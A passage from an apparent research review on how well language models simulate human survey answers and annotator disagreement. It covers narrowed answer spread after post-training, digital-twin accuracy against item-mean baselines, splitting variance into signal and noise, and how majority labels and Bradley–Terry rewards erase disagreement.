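Ziaei tried reinforcement learning on Qwen to see whether a different kind of training would preserve the spread. Rewarding the model for matching each respondent's own answer barely changed accuracy or spread after 50,000 training examples. Ziaei attributes this to respondents with the same persona giving different answers, so that the reward favors different answers from one example to the next.

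Training with the reward for popular answers raised accuracy to 47.5% but cut the spread ratio from 0.73 to 0.21. This drop is consistent with the reward, which is highest when the model always gives the most popular answer. On the importance of family, the model gave a single answer within each country.

Neither of the rewards used in the two runs restored the spread. Both ignore how often the model already gives an answer, so the runs don't rule out restoring the spread through reinforcement learning with a different reward. Ziaei recovered part of Tulu's lost spread without retraining, by replacing a few of its answers with another model's.

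### Better averages without better variances

A study of emotional judgments, *Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models* (2025), also found that fine-tuning improved predictions of the average rating more than predictions of the spread. Cognitive appraisals are judgments about an event, such as who caused it or whether it was fair. The main test set, EnVent, contains 1,200 event descriptions, each rated by five people on 21 such questions.

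The fine-tuned model was DeBERTa, a small language model that classifies text rather than writing it. The table compares it with four chatbots that received only a prompt. Each figure is an average error, so lower is better.

| Model | Wasserstein distance | Error in the mean | Error in the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rating | 1.392 | 1.275 | 0.883 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.773 | 0.665 | 0.837 |
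| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.094 | 0.904 | 0.826 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.078 | 0.919 | 0.817 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.012 | 0.926 | 0.820 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.945 | 0.852 | 0.736 |

DeBERTa predicted the means by far the most accurately and was also best at predicting the distributions, but it predicted the variances less accurately than every chatbot. Three of the four chatbots beat it by only about 0.01 to 0.02, a very small difference given that the human variances come from five raters. The result also doesn't show that DeBERTa's ratings were too narrow, because average absolute error doesn't distinguish variances that are too large from ones that are too small.

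The training method probably explains much of the weakness. The researchers built each of DeBERTa's training targets from a single rating, spreading some probability to neighboring ratings along a bell curve. DeBERTa therefore learned the amount of disagreement they assumed, not the actual disagreement about each event. The chatbots also had an advantage, because the researchers chose the temperature that best matched the chatbots' answers to the human distribution.

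DeBERTa's better averages held up on another set of short event descriptions, but not on long Reddit posts about COVID-19, where the model did worse than the majority rating on both means and variances. That test contained only 40 posts with two raters each, so its variance results are weak evidence.

### Consensus questions and contested questions

The benefit of general post-training depends on how much people disagree. *SimBench* compares 13 models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. It measures disagreement with normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when all answers are equally common.

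On questions with near-consensus, instruction tuning raised scores by up to 40 points, where 100 is a perfect match. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, roughly that of a 60/30/10 split (0.82). On more contested questions, the models did better before tuning. The correlation between entropy and the benefit was −0.94, but this is based on averages over groups of questions, and individual questions probably follow the pattern less closely.

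Instruction tuning helped overall, and a statistical breakdown divides its effect into two parts. Tuning directly added 6.46 points, probably because the models followed the task better, but subtracted 1.74 points by making their predictions more concentrated.

Part of this pattern may come from how *SimBench* obtained the predictions. It took probabilities directly from the untuned models but asked the tuned ones to write out percentages. Also, on contested questions, where people's answers are almost evenly split, a model that gives every option a similar probability will score well without using any information about the question.

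In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) avoid the difference in method by giving the same two tests to models before and after post-training. They used three such pairs of models and 59 survey questions about economics. In one test, the models answered in their own words as individual participants, and another language model sorted the replies into the survey's categories. In the other, the models directly estimated the percentage of people who chose each answer.

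When the models answered as individuals, post-training made the distributions worse in all three pairs. The average Wasserstein distance rose from 0.42–0.46 to 0.57–0.70, while a uniform guess scores 0.58. Sampling the post-trained models at a temperature of 1.5 did not prevent this. When asked for percentages, the post-trained models were clearly better in two pairs and about equal in the third. The models therefore retain information about disagreement after post-training, but it is harder to see in their individual answers.

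Post-training also increased the differences the models showed between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, from about 70% of their real size to about twice their real size.

Specialized training on human behavior doesn't have to reduce the variety of a model's answers. *SimBench* includes Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on choices from psychology experiments. Centaur scored higher than the original Llama and kept the original's strength on contested questions. But its overall score was 8.5, compared with 16.6 for Llama's ordinary chat version, which did better on questions with a consensus.

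### Models from 2026

Newer models still give answers that vary too little. Ye and colleagues tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on experiments held out from the training data of their own model, Chiron. In one comparison, each model's answers did not vary at all within the experimental conditions.

Too little variation makes treatments look stronger than they are, because Cohen's d divides the difference between conditions by the standard deviation. A difference of half a point gives a d of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 1, but a d of 2 if it is 0.25. Before Ye and colleagues fine-tuned it to create Chiron, the open Qwen model had an average error in d of 0.80, smaller than any of the three leading models' errors. Narrow answers also create false discoveries. Where the human experiment had found no significant effect, the four models without this fine-tuning correctly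 produced none in only 2 to 5 cases, while Chiron did so in 14.

Chiron shows that fine-tuning can also restore variety. Its synthetic training data contained many different answers to each prompt, so always giving the same typical answer would have increased the training loss.

Ye and colleagues also asked the models to estimate personality traits from people's Reddit posts. The estimates of the three leading models had spread ratios of 0.38 to 0.41, compared with 0.52 for Qwen and 0.57 for Chiron. These low ratios are weaker evidence of a fault, because a predictor that minimizes squared error has a spread ratio equal to its correlation with the true scores. The leading models' correlations averaged at most 0.35 across five datasets. If their correlations on the Reddit data were similar, their estimates varied about as much as they should.

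The same reasoning applies to surveys. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini's answers to two questions had about a quarter of the human variance, or a spread ratio of about 0.5. A conventional statistical predictor's answers, based on the same six facts about each person, also varied too little, so some of the narrowing came from the limited information. GPT-5.4-mini's answers varied much less still, and using a single random draw per person hardly changed the result.

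In another recent test, fine-tuning brought the spread closer to the human level. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) registered their predictions for 22 questions before a survey of Baltimore residents began. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average variance of GPT-4.1's answers rose from 0.06 to 0.09 after fine-tuning on an earlier year of the survey, compared with 0.10 for human answers.

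Each persona in the Baltimore test contained 258 of a respondent's earlier answers, which is far more detail than the 60 words in the World Values Survey test. More detail gives a model more basis for predicting different answers for different people. But the wider spread didn't make the distributions match the human ones. After fine-tuning, a statistical test still found differences on at least 21 of the 22 questions, compared with 20 before.

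### When narrowing is harmless

Narrow predictions do little harm when nearly everyone agrees. On the importance of family, every model for which Ziaei gives separate results was 88% to 90% accurate, with a spread ratio below 0.25. If 90% of people choose "very important" and the rest choose the next option, a model that always predicts "very important" has a spread ratio of 0, but its average is off by only a tenth of a point.

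A simulator that predicts each person's average answer should also produce predictions with a narrow spread. This becomes a problem when a researcher treats the predictions as a sample of the population, for example to measure disagreement or the size of a treatment effect.

The Baltimore survey shows both harmless and harmful narrowing. Before fine-tuning, every simulated respondent answered "never" when asked how often they cycle. Real residents' answers were nearly as uniform, averaging 0.95 on a scale where "never" is 1. On walking, 85% of simulated respondents answered "a few times a week", but only 16% of real residents did. The simulated answers suggested broad agreement in both cases, and Bafna and colleagues could tell which was right only by asking real people.

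## Whether the model tells one person from another

To test whether a simulator matches opinions to the right people, researchers need many answers from each person, including some withheld from the model. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a public dataset that provides them. A representative sample of 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions over four waves, on subjects such as personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. The fourth wave repeated 88 earlier questions, so researchers can also measure how consistently people answer.

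### The megastudy of digital twins

Researchers often call a simulator of one person a digital twin. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited people from the Twin-2K-500 sample to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how likely they were to share an article or apply for a job. GPT-4.1 received each person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters, and predicted the new ones. The researchers also tried shorter personas. The table gives the normalized accuracy of the predictions and the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, calculated separately for each outcome and then averaged.

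| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, random guess without a model | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| None, same prompt for everyone | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Hundreds of earlier answers did not measurably improve accuracy over 14 demographic facts. They raised the correlation, but only to 0.20. The correlation is above zero even without a persona because some participants saw different versions of a question.

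A model's correlation with people's answers can improve without its accuracy improving, because it can rank two people correctly without getting closer to either answer. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Predicting 3 for both is off by one point each time. Predicting 3 and 5 is off by the same amount, but correctly ranks the second person as feeling less in control.

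The full personas did not move the predictions far from the model's defaults. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed on average by 0.175 from the answers the model gave without a persona and by 0.252 from the real people's answers.

### Comparison with the item mean

Ahn and colleagues tested whether such simulators predict individuals better than the item-mean baseline, which predicts that each person will give the average answer of the other participants. Besides the megastudy, they scored the twins released with Twin-2K-500, GPT-3's answers to four questions from the American National Election Studies (ANES), and Kolluri and colleagues' Socrates model on experiments held out from training. Accuracy ranges from 0 to 100, but its definition varies between datasets, so scores can be compared only within a row.

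| Dataset | Model | De-meaned R² | Model's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 4.4% | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 5.3% | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 10.8% | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| SocSci210 | Socrates after DPO | 1.8% | 71.4 | 73.3 |

The baseline was more accurate in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. It had an advantage because it had access to human answers, while the model's own item means in the megastudy were off by an average of 8.6 points out of 100. The baseline could therefore have been more accurate even if the models captured some differences between individuals.

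De-meaned R² shows that the models' predictions captured some, but not much, of the variation between people. Even if GPT-4.1's megastudy predictions had the correct mean for each item and were rescaled as well as possible, their root-mean-square error would be only about 3% lower than that of predicting the item mean for everyone.

### Splitting deviations into signal and noise

A low R² could mean that the model misses lasting differences between people, or that people answer too inconsistently for anyone to predict. Asking the same people the same questions again can help distinguish these explanations. In the invented example below, four people rate two statements on two occasions, and each number is a rating's deviation from the statement's mean.

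| | Drinks tax, first time | Drinks tax, second time | Horror films, first time | Horror films, second time | Person's average each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +4 | +4 | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Ben | −2 | 0 | +4 | +2 | +1 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Dev | −2 | −4 | 0 | +2 | −1 |

The variance, or average squared deviation, is 6 on each occasion. To find the part that repeats, a researcher can multiply each deviation from the first occasion by the matching one from the second and average the eight products. Temporary changes that are unrelated between occasions cancel out. This average is 5, so five sixths of the variance is stable signal and the remaining sixth is noise.

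Some of the stable variance comes from a general tendency to give high or low answers. Ana and Ben average one point above the mean both times, while Chloe and Dev average one point below it. Multiplying each person's two deviations from the mean and averaging the products gives 1, so this tendency accounts for 1 of the 5 units of stable variance. The other 4 come from question-specific differences. Ana, for example, likes the tax more and horror films less than we would expect from her general tendency.

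Ahn and colleagues fitted a statistical model with the same logic to 49 questions that Twin-2K-500 participants answered twice:

| Part of the deviation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| General tendency | 6.4% |
| Question-specific differences | 54.8% |
| Noise | 38.8% |

The two stable parts add up to the retest ceiling of 61.2%, and GPT-4.1-mini's R² of 5.3% is about 9% of that, so people's inconsistent answers explain only part of the model's poor score. The question-specific differences are about 8.5 times as large as the general tendency. Knowing that someone tends to give high ratings therefore helps very little, and a simulator needs information about how that person feels about the subject of the question.

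### How much of the signal the model recovers

Ahn and colleagues calculated how much of the variance in each part of the stable signal a linear prediction could explain. Participants' own earlier answers explained 58% of the variance in question-specific differences, compared with about 10% for the model. For the general tendency, the figures were 88% and 32%.

Noise in the earlier answers explains almost all of what those answers miss. The question-specific differences account for 54.8% of the variance, and the noise mixed with them accounts for about 37.5%. An earlier answer should therefore recover about 54.8 / (54.8 + 37.5), or 59%, which is close to the measured value.

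The 58% is evidence that people's question-specific views last, but it isn't a fair target for a simulator. When a question is new, the model has no earlier answer from that person to draw on and has to infer their response from their answers to other questions.

The model's results, which average 10%, also differ greatly between kinds of question. Both columns of the table below give percentages of the variance in deviations within each set of questions.

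| Questions | Stable question-specific differences | Recovered by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7 | 13.4 |
| Estimated public support for those policies | 33.9 | 1.5 |
| The other 29 questions | 49.7 | 0.4 |

The model recovered about a quarter of the available signal for people's own policy views and less than a hundredth for the 29 other questions. For most of the questions, its predictions barely distinguished people who gave high answers from people who gave low ones. The personas included each person's political party and ideology, which probably explains much of the success on policy.

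### What a longer persona adds

In the megastudy, with the temperature set to zero, de-meaned R² was 0.1% without a persona, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record. Much of the gain from demographics to the full record came from predicting people's general tendency. Recovery of that tendency rose from 0 to 1.55 percentage points of the variance in deviations, while recovery of question-specific differences rose from 3.11 to 4.31 points.

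Ahn and colleagues estimate that 47.8 points of question-specific signal were available. The megastudy asked each question only once, so they had to assume its answers were as stable as those in Twin-2K-500. Changing the model did not help either. GPT-5, DeepSeek and two Gemini models scored between 2.2% and 3.4% with the full persona.

Ahn and colleagues got better predictions from the same records with a much simpler method, ridge regression, which is a linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. It used each person's earlier answers to predict their deviation, and reached an R² of 9.0% in the megastudy and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times the language model's score. The comparison is unequal because the regression learned from other participants' answers to the target question, which the language model never received. Still, the result shows that the personas contained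 useful information that the model did not turn into accurate predictions.

Even the regression's 15.4% is only a quarter of the stable signal. People's records may lack much of what distinguishes them on a new question, although a more flexible method might find more in them.

If relevance matters more than length, a model should predict better when it sees the earlier answers closest to the question. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* with 500 members of a long-running Dutch household panel. Without a persona, GPT-5.4 matched people's exact answers to the panel's regular questionnaires 47.8% of the time. Thirty-four background facts raised this to 50.7%, and a written summary of earlier answers raised it to 52.1%. Adding the earlier answers closest in meaning to the target questions raised it to 53.1%.

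Relevant answers helped, but the total gain was only about five points. When the researchers clustered respondents by their answers, the simulated answers also failed to reproduce the groups found in the real data. On an index where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groups, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and persona scored 0.011 or less, and the best scored 0.13.

Models given people's own writing have performed similarly. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tests how well models predict personality questionnaire results and finds that many stay close to population averages or to their own defaults, even when their average error is low. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

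### Fine-tuning on individual answers

Training on averages would naturally teach a model to ignore individuals, but two models trained on individual answers also lost individual information. Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reproduce each participant's Twin-2K-500 answers, then tested it on the megastudy. The team behind Twin-2K-500 fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on the records of 500 people. Ahn and colleagues compared both models with their untuned versions:

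| | Megastudy, before | Megastudy, after | Twin-2K-500, before | Twin-2K-500, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median spread ratio | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Question-specific differences recovered (points) | 4.31 | 1.71 | 5.67 | 0.52 |
| General tendency recovered (points) | 1.55 | 2.22 | 1.99 | 0.89 |
| Correlation of item means | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Average error in item means (out of 100) | 8.6 | 20.3 | 11.5 | 11.8 |

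In the megastudy, fine-tuning brought the spread of responses close to the human level, but the added variation did not match the real differences between people. Checking only the spread would have made the training look successful. Both models became less accurate about individuals and about item means, so there was no trade-off between the two.

Part of the loss may come from how the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 formatted its answers, since Peng and colleagues found that it followed instructions less well. When the software forced it into a fixed answer format, the error in its item means was 9.5 points, close to the untuned model's 8.7. But formatting problems can't explain all of the loss, because its de-meaned R² was still only 1.9%, compared with 3.1% for the untuned model at its default temperature.

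Two models are too few to show that fine-tuning usually has this effect. The megastudy model also had to apply what it had learned to entirely new questions. The published description of the Twin-2K-500 model leaves out the training objective and which 500 people supplied the training data.

Both models used one set of weights for everybody, so only the persona told them whose answer to predict. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aplaud*, give each respondent a few weights of their own. They first fine-tune a model on everyone's answers and break the resulting change in each weight matrix into a set of shared directions. They then freeze those directions and learn a small correction for each person that changes how strongly the model uses them:

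person's weights = original weights + s × U(Σ + C)Vᵀ

U and V contain the shared directions, Σ contains their usual strengths, C contains the person's correction, and s sets the overall scale. With 64 directions, C has 4,096 numbers per weight matrix, compared with 524,288 for a standard separate adapter. The full method adds another small correction outside the shared directions. Li and colleagues report accuracy at least as good as with separate adapters. The method requires answers from each person it simulates, typically 20 to 40 in a survey.

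### Interviews and the 85% result

The best-known evidence that models can simulate individuals comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on social issues. The participants then answered surveys, and repeated them two weeks later. In the first version of the paper, models given the interview transcripts predicted participants' answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

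That percentage means little unless it is compared with the score from guessing the same answer for everyone. In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues report that the sample's most common answer to each question was right 59.3% of the time, while participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. Guessing the most common answer would therefore be 75% as accurate as participants were at repeating their own answers.

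Ahn and colleagues criticized the first version for lacking such a baseline. The revision includes one, and the interviews still look useful. The revision also replaces the original model with Claude Opus 5.5 and adds simulations that use survey answers. The last column of the table places each method on a scale where 0% is the result of giving the most common answer and 100% is people's own consistency.

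| Method | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 79% |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Predicting the same answer for everyone could score at most 59.3%, so the gains must come from information about individuals. Correlations across people on the same question support this. For questions with ordered answers, the correlation was 0.64 for the model with interviews and surveys, and 0.76 for people's own answers when retested. These figures estimate correlations between the opinions underlying the answers. Such estimates are usually higher than ordinary correlations such as the megastudy's 0.20, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

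Fine-tuning also helped here, raising Qwen's accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. The same model fine-tuned with demographics alone reached 62.2%. Both fine-tuned versions had trained on other participants' answers to the test questions, so both could learn how common each answer was. The 13-point difference between them therefore reflects the information about each person in the interviews and surveys. Training on the test questions also made the task much easier than the megastudy's, where the fine-tuned model was tested on new questions.

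The personas were also unusually relevant to the questions. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one remaining question in ten and enough information to infer it for about four in ten. For example, a model can infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The survey personas contained the person's answers to other questions from the same survey. Length mattered less, since a random fifth of the interview transcript still gave 67.1% accuracy.

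The models were much worse at predicting choices when the interviews and surveys contained little relevant information. Participants played five games for real money, which tested how much they gave, trusted and cooperated. Within each game, the correlation between real and simulated choices averaged 0.11 when the models were given interviews and surveys and 0.04 when they were given demographics, compared with 0.44 between people's original choices and their choices on a retest. The fine-tuned models had the lowest average error on these games even though they predicted the same answer for nearly everyone.

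Some of the paper's headline correlations make individual prediction look better than it was. For personality, the interview model's correlation of 0.83 compares the pattern of five trait scores within each person, so a model can do well by predicting high scores on the traits where people generally score high. Across people, the correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the retest. Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, which sells simulated consumers, and a fourth owns shares in it. The company was founded after the original study but before the revision.

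The interviews and the megastudy differ in their models, personas and questions, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested whether relevant personas are enough. They reconstructed 12 behavioral experiments from Twin-2K-500 and found that the twins often reproduced average effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average. They then added a study of how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, where a person's party bears directly on the answer. Newer models and richer personas improved some results but did not reliably reduce the number of human answers the researchers needed.

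## Majority labels and averaged preferences from annotators

Developers also train models on people's judgments of text, such as whether a comment is offensive or which of two chatbot replies is better. Several of these people, called annotators, often rate the same text. If the developer combines their ratings into a single label, the training data no longer shows where they disagreed.

### What a 3–2 vote loses

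One comment in a dataset of offensive language tells men to respect their girlfriends and not to call them names, and it repeats the names. As Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, report, three annotators rated it 0 (not offensive) and two rated it 2 (offensive), on a scale where 1 means "maybe". Some annotators probably reacted to the insulting words and others to the writer's intention. The developer can turn the five ratings into several different training targets:

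| Method | Target for this comment |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 60% not offensive, 40% offensive |
| Majority label | Not offensive |
| Average | 0.8 |
| Average, rounded to the scale | 1 (maybe) |

The majority label is the same as for a comment that all five annotators found harmless, so a model trained with cross-entropy should learn to give "not offensive" a probability near 100% in both cases. The average of 0.8 retains more information, but rounding it produces a rating that none of the annotators gave. The average also can't show whether the annotators were divided or merely unsure, because one "not offensive" and four "maybe" ratings would have the same average.

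Majority labels are also unreliable when the vote is close. If 60% of all possible annotators consider the comment harmless and the rest consider it offensive, a new panel of five would label it offensive by majority vote 32% of the time.

### One reward for two groups

The usual way to fit a reward model to people's choices between chatbot replies, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each reply a single score:

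probability that people prefer A to B = σ(reward of A − reward of B)

Here σ is the same function as in direct preference optimization (DPO). Suppose half of users want a brief reply to some question and half want a detailed one. The best-fitting model gives both replies the same reward, just as it would if every user were indifferent. If 60% prefer the brief reply, its reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The reward model still represents the 60/40 split, but a chatbot trained only to maximize the reward would always answer briefly.

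With three replies, the majority's favorite can lose. Suppose the third reply is long and rambling, and the two groups rank the replies as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of users | Brief | Detailed | Rambling |
| 40% of users | Detailed | Rambling | Brief |

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that rewards fitted to such pooled choices rank the replies by Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer a reply to another option. If users compare every pair equally often, the brief reply scores 0.6, the detailed one 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7, and the rambling one 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The detailed reply therefore gets the highest reward, although 60% of users prefer the brief one. The best-fitting model predicts that 58% of users prefer the detailed reply to the brief one, when only 40% do.

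This could be a reasonable compromise, since the detailed reply is nobody's last choice. But the developer may not realize that the training method led to this compromise. The result also depends on which replies people compare, since the brief reply would win if the rambling one were left out.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that this kind of averaging can also dilute a large group's strong preference or erase a rare but important one, and that annotators who understand the rule could manipulate the result through their labels. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) adds that the most likely reward function is often not the best one for any individual. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), further training then shifts the chatbot's probabilities towards replies with higher Borda scores. *One fish,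 two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) found that models with preference training generally showed less diversity than their counterparts without it.

Reward models also match human ratings less closely on replies that divide annotators. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 independent judgments of each example. They found this pattern in both reward models and chatbots acting as judges, even when the replies were of similar overall quality.

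*Position: Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that models should instead learn each user's preferences separately, because pooled training serves an "average user" who may not exist. It also warns that personalized models could manipulate people or trap them in filter bubbles.

### When disagreement is a mistake

Majority voting makes sense when a question has a right answer. If each of five annotators independently finds it 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time. A model trained on all five labels would also learn to reproduce their mistakes.

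A developer may also want to remove disagreement caused by vague instructions. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labeled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Their agreement on whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics was poor, so they wrote clearer rules and labeled the texts again. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their score rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

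Part of that gain may come from practice, since the same three people wrote the new rules and had already labeled the texts once. But most of the recent language models tested also agreed with them more closely under the new rules, which practice can't explain. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

Clearer rules are less helpful when the researcher wants to know how people react. A detailed definition of "offensive" could make annotators agree on the comment about girlfriends, but their labels would then show whether it fits the definition, not how many readers it would offend, which is what a simulator of public reactions has to predict. Nakamura and colleagues also warn that forcing unclear texts into a category can raise agreement while making the labels less valid.

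### Telling carelessness from real differences

Some checks are meant to catch careless annotators. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot replies on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness. According to the extended version of the paper, they excluded about a quarter of their recruits for failing two attention checks, finishing a 15-minute survey in under five minutes, or giving the same rating on all five qualities. Identical ratings are suspicious when someone strongly agrees that a reply is both toxic and helpful, but a person who sincerely felt neutral about all five qualities could also be excluded.

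To build a set of contested texts, Ni and colleagues required at least two annotators to disagree with the majority. If each of five annotators has a 5% chance of mislabeling a text by accident, 23% of texts will get at least one accidental label, but only 2% will get two or more. The rule therefore excludes most texts where the disagreement is accidental, but it also excludes texts where a single annotator had a good reason to disagree.

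Nakamura and colleagues found that disagreement was concentrated in certain texts, whereas random carelessness alone would have spread it evenly. In the seven studies where the three coders agreed most, two randomly drawn model answers differed 7.5% of the time on texts the coders labeled unanimously, and 25% of the time on texts that split them. Crowd workers also disagreed more about the texts that split the coders. These patterns are good evidence that something about the texts or the rules causes disagreement, but they can't distinguish ambiguous wording from differences in values.

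### Predicting disagreement without repeated labels

Ni and colleagues tested whether language models can predict annotator disagreement without several human labels for each text. They used one dataset on hate speech, one on preferences between chatbot replies, and three on emotions in online comments, split into positive, negative and ambiguous. The models had 8 billion to 671 billion parameters and received the annotation guidelines and an instruction to consider why people might disagree.

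The researchers either asked a model what percentage of annotators would give a label, or asked it ten times for the most likely human label and counted the answers. On contested texts, the stated percentages were closer than the counts to the actual percentages of annotators in 98% of comparisons. Counting was usually better at predicting the majority label, so a developer who chooses a method by its accuracy on majority labels may pick the one that hides disagreement.

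They also compared ordinary chat models with models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, which represent reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, software checks whether an answer to a math or coding problem is correct and rewards the model accordingly. The table gives the gap in percentage points between predicted and human shares on contested texts, averaged across the five datasets and five model sizes.

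| Type of model | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, immediate answer | 26.0 | 24.3 |
| Chat model, step-by-step reasoning | 21.1 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 series | 24.6 | 26.4 |

On all five datasets, the DeepSeek-R1 models did worse than chat models that reasoned step by step, with or without examples. Their results against chat models that answered immediately were mixed. Reasoning itself therefore doesn't seem to be the problem, although forcing the DeepSeek-R1 models to reason longer rarely helped.

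To find an explanation, the researchers read 40 cases where DeepSeek-R1 and the related chat model DeepSeek-V3 made different predictions. In 85% of them, DeepSeek-R1 focused on the guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while DeepSeek-V3 took into account annotators with different backgrounds. Reinforcement learning on problems with one right answer could encourage DeepSeek-R1's approach. The evidence is limited because only the largest of the five DeepSeek-R1 models went through this training. The four smaller ones were trained to imitate its output.

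None of these average results is good. On every contested text, between a third and a half of the annotators disagreed with the majority, so always predicting 50% would be off by at most 17 points. However, this guess relies on the texts being contested, which the models had to infer.

Much smaller models fine-tuned on the share of annotators who chose each label often predicted disagreement better than larger prompted models. On a random sample of hate-speech texts, the correlation between predicted and human variance was 0.55 for DeBERTa, a fine-tuned model, and 0.46 for the best prompted model. But on preferences between chatbot replies, it was 0.02 for DeBERTa and 0.23 for the best prompted model. Fine-tuning also requires thousands of texts with several labels each, which most projects don't have.

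### How much the text reveals

Ratings on a scale show whether and how strongly people disagree. Zhang and Çöltekin trained small neural networks to predict the variance of such ratings from the text alone. Their three datasets covered offensive language, hate speech and toxicity, and averaged about 4, 11 and 5 ratings per text. The rank correlation between predicted and observed variance was about 0.3 to 0.45, so the models could partly sort texts by how much raters disagreed.

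Predicting the variance directly and calculating it from a predicted distribution of ratings worked about equally well. Even a model trained on ratings reduced to two categories reached correlations of 0.29 to 0.44, so the finer scale added little to this ranking.

The models underestimated disagreement on the most divisive texts. Zhang and Çöltekin measure opposition between annotators with an index that runs from 0 to 1:

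opposition index = 2 × (smaller of the low and high shares) × (1 − middle share)

For the 3–2 comment, the low share is 0.6, the high share is 0.4 and the middle share is 0, so the index is 0.8. When the observed index was close to 1, the models predicted an index of about 0.4 on average.

Small panels account for some of these errors, because a few ratings give only a rough estimate of how much people disagree. Even a perfect prediction of the true variance would therefore correlate imperfectly with the observed variance. Correlations were highest on the hate-speech dataset, which had the most ratings per text, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

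The rest of the error may come from the annotators. A text doesn't indicate who will rate it, and a panel with different politics or experiences could split differently over the same text.

### Demographics and annotator identity

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested how much it helps to know who is rating. They combined five datasets in which US annotators had rated the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment of texts. These contain 147,297 ratings of 21,632 texts by 2,614 people. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict each person's own rating from one of four inputs:

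| Input | New texts, familiar annotators | New annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Baseline | Baseline |
| Text, age, gender, race and education | Small gain | Negligible gain |
| Text and an ID number for the annotator | Large gain | Negligible gain |
| Text, demographics and ID number | About the same as ID alone | Negligible gain |

An ID number can't help predict a new annotator's ratings, because the model has no earlier ratings from that person. Demographics could have helped if the model had learned how they relate to ratings, but they didn't help.

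Orlikowski and colleagues compared people whose combination of four demographic facts was unique in the test data with people whose combination was common, to explain the small gain for familiar annotators. Demographics helped mainly with the people whose combination was unique. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her habits without learning anything about Hispanic women.

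ID numbers helped most on disputed texts. When the researchers split the texts in half by level of disagreement, adding the ID greatly reduced the Wasserstein distance in the more disputed half. In four of the five tasks, the predicted distributions became almost as accurate for that half as for the other.

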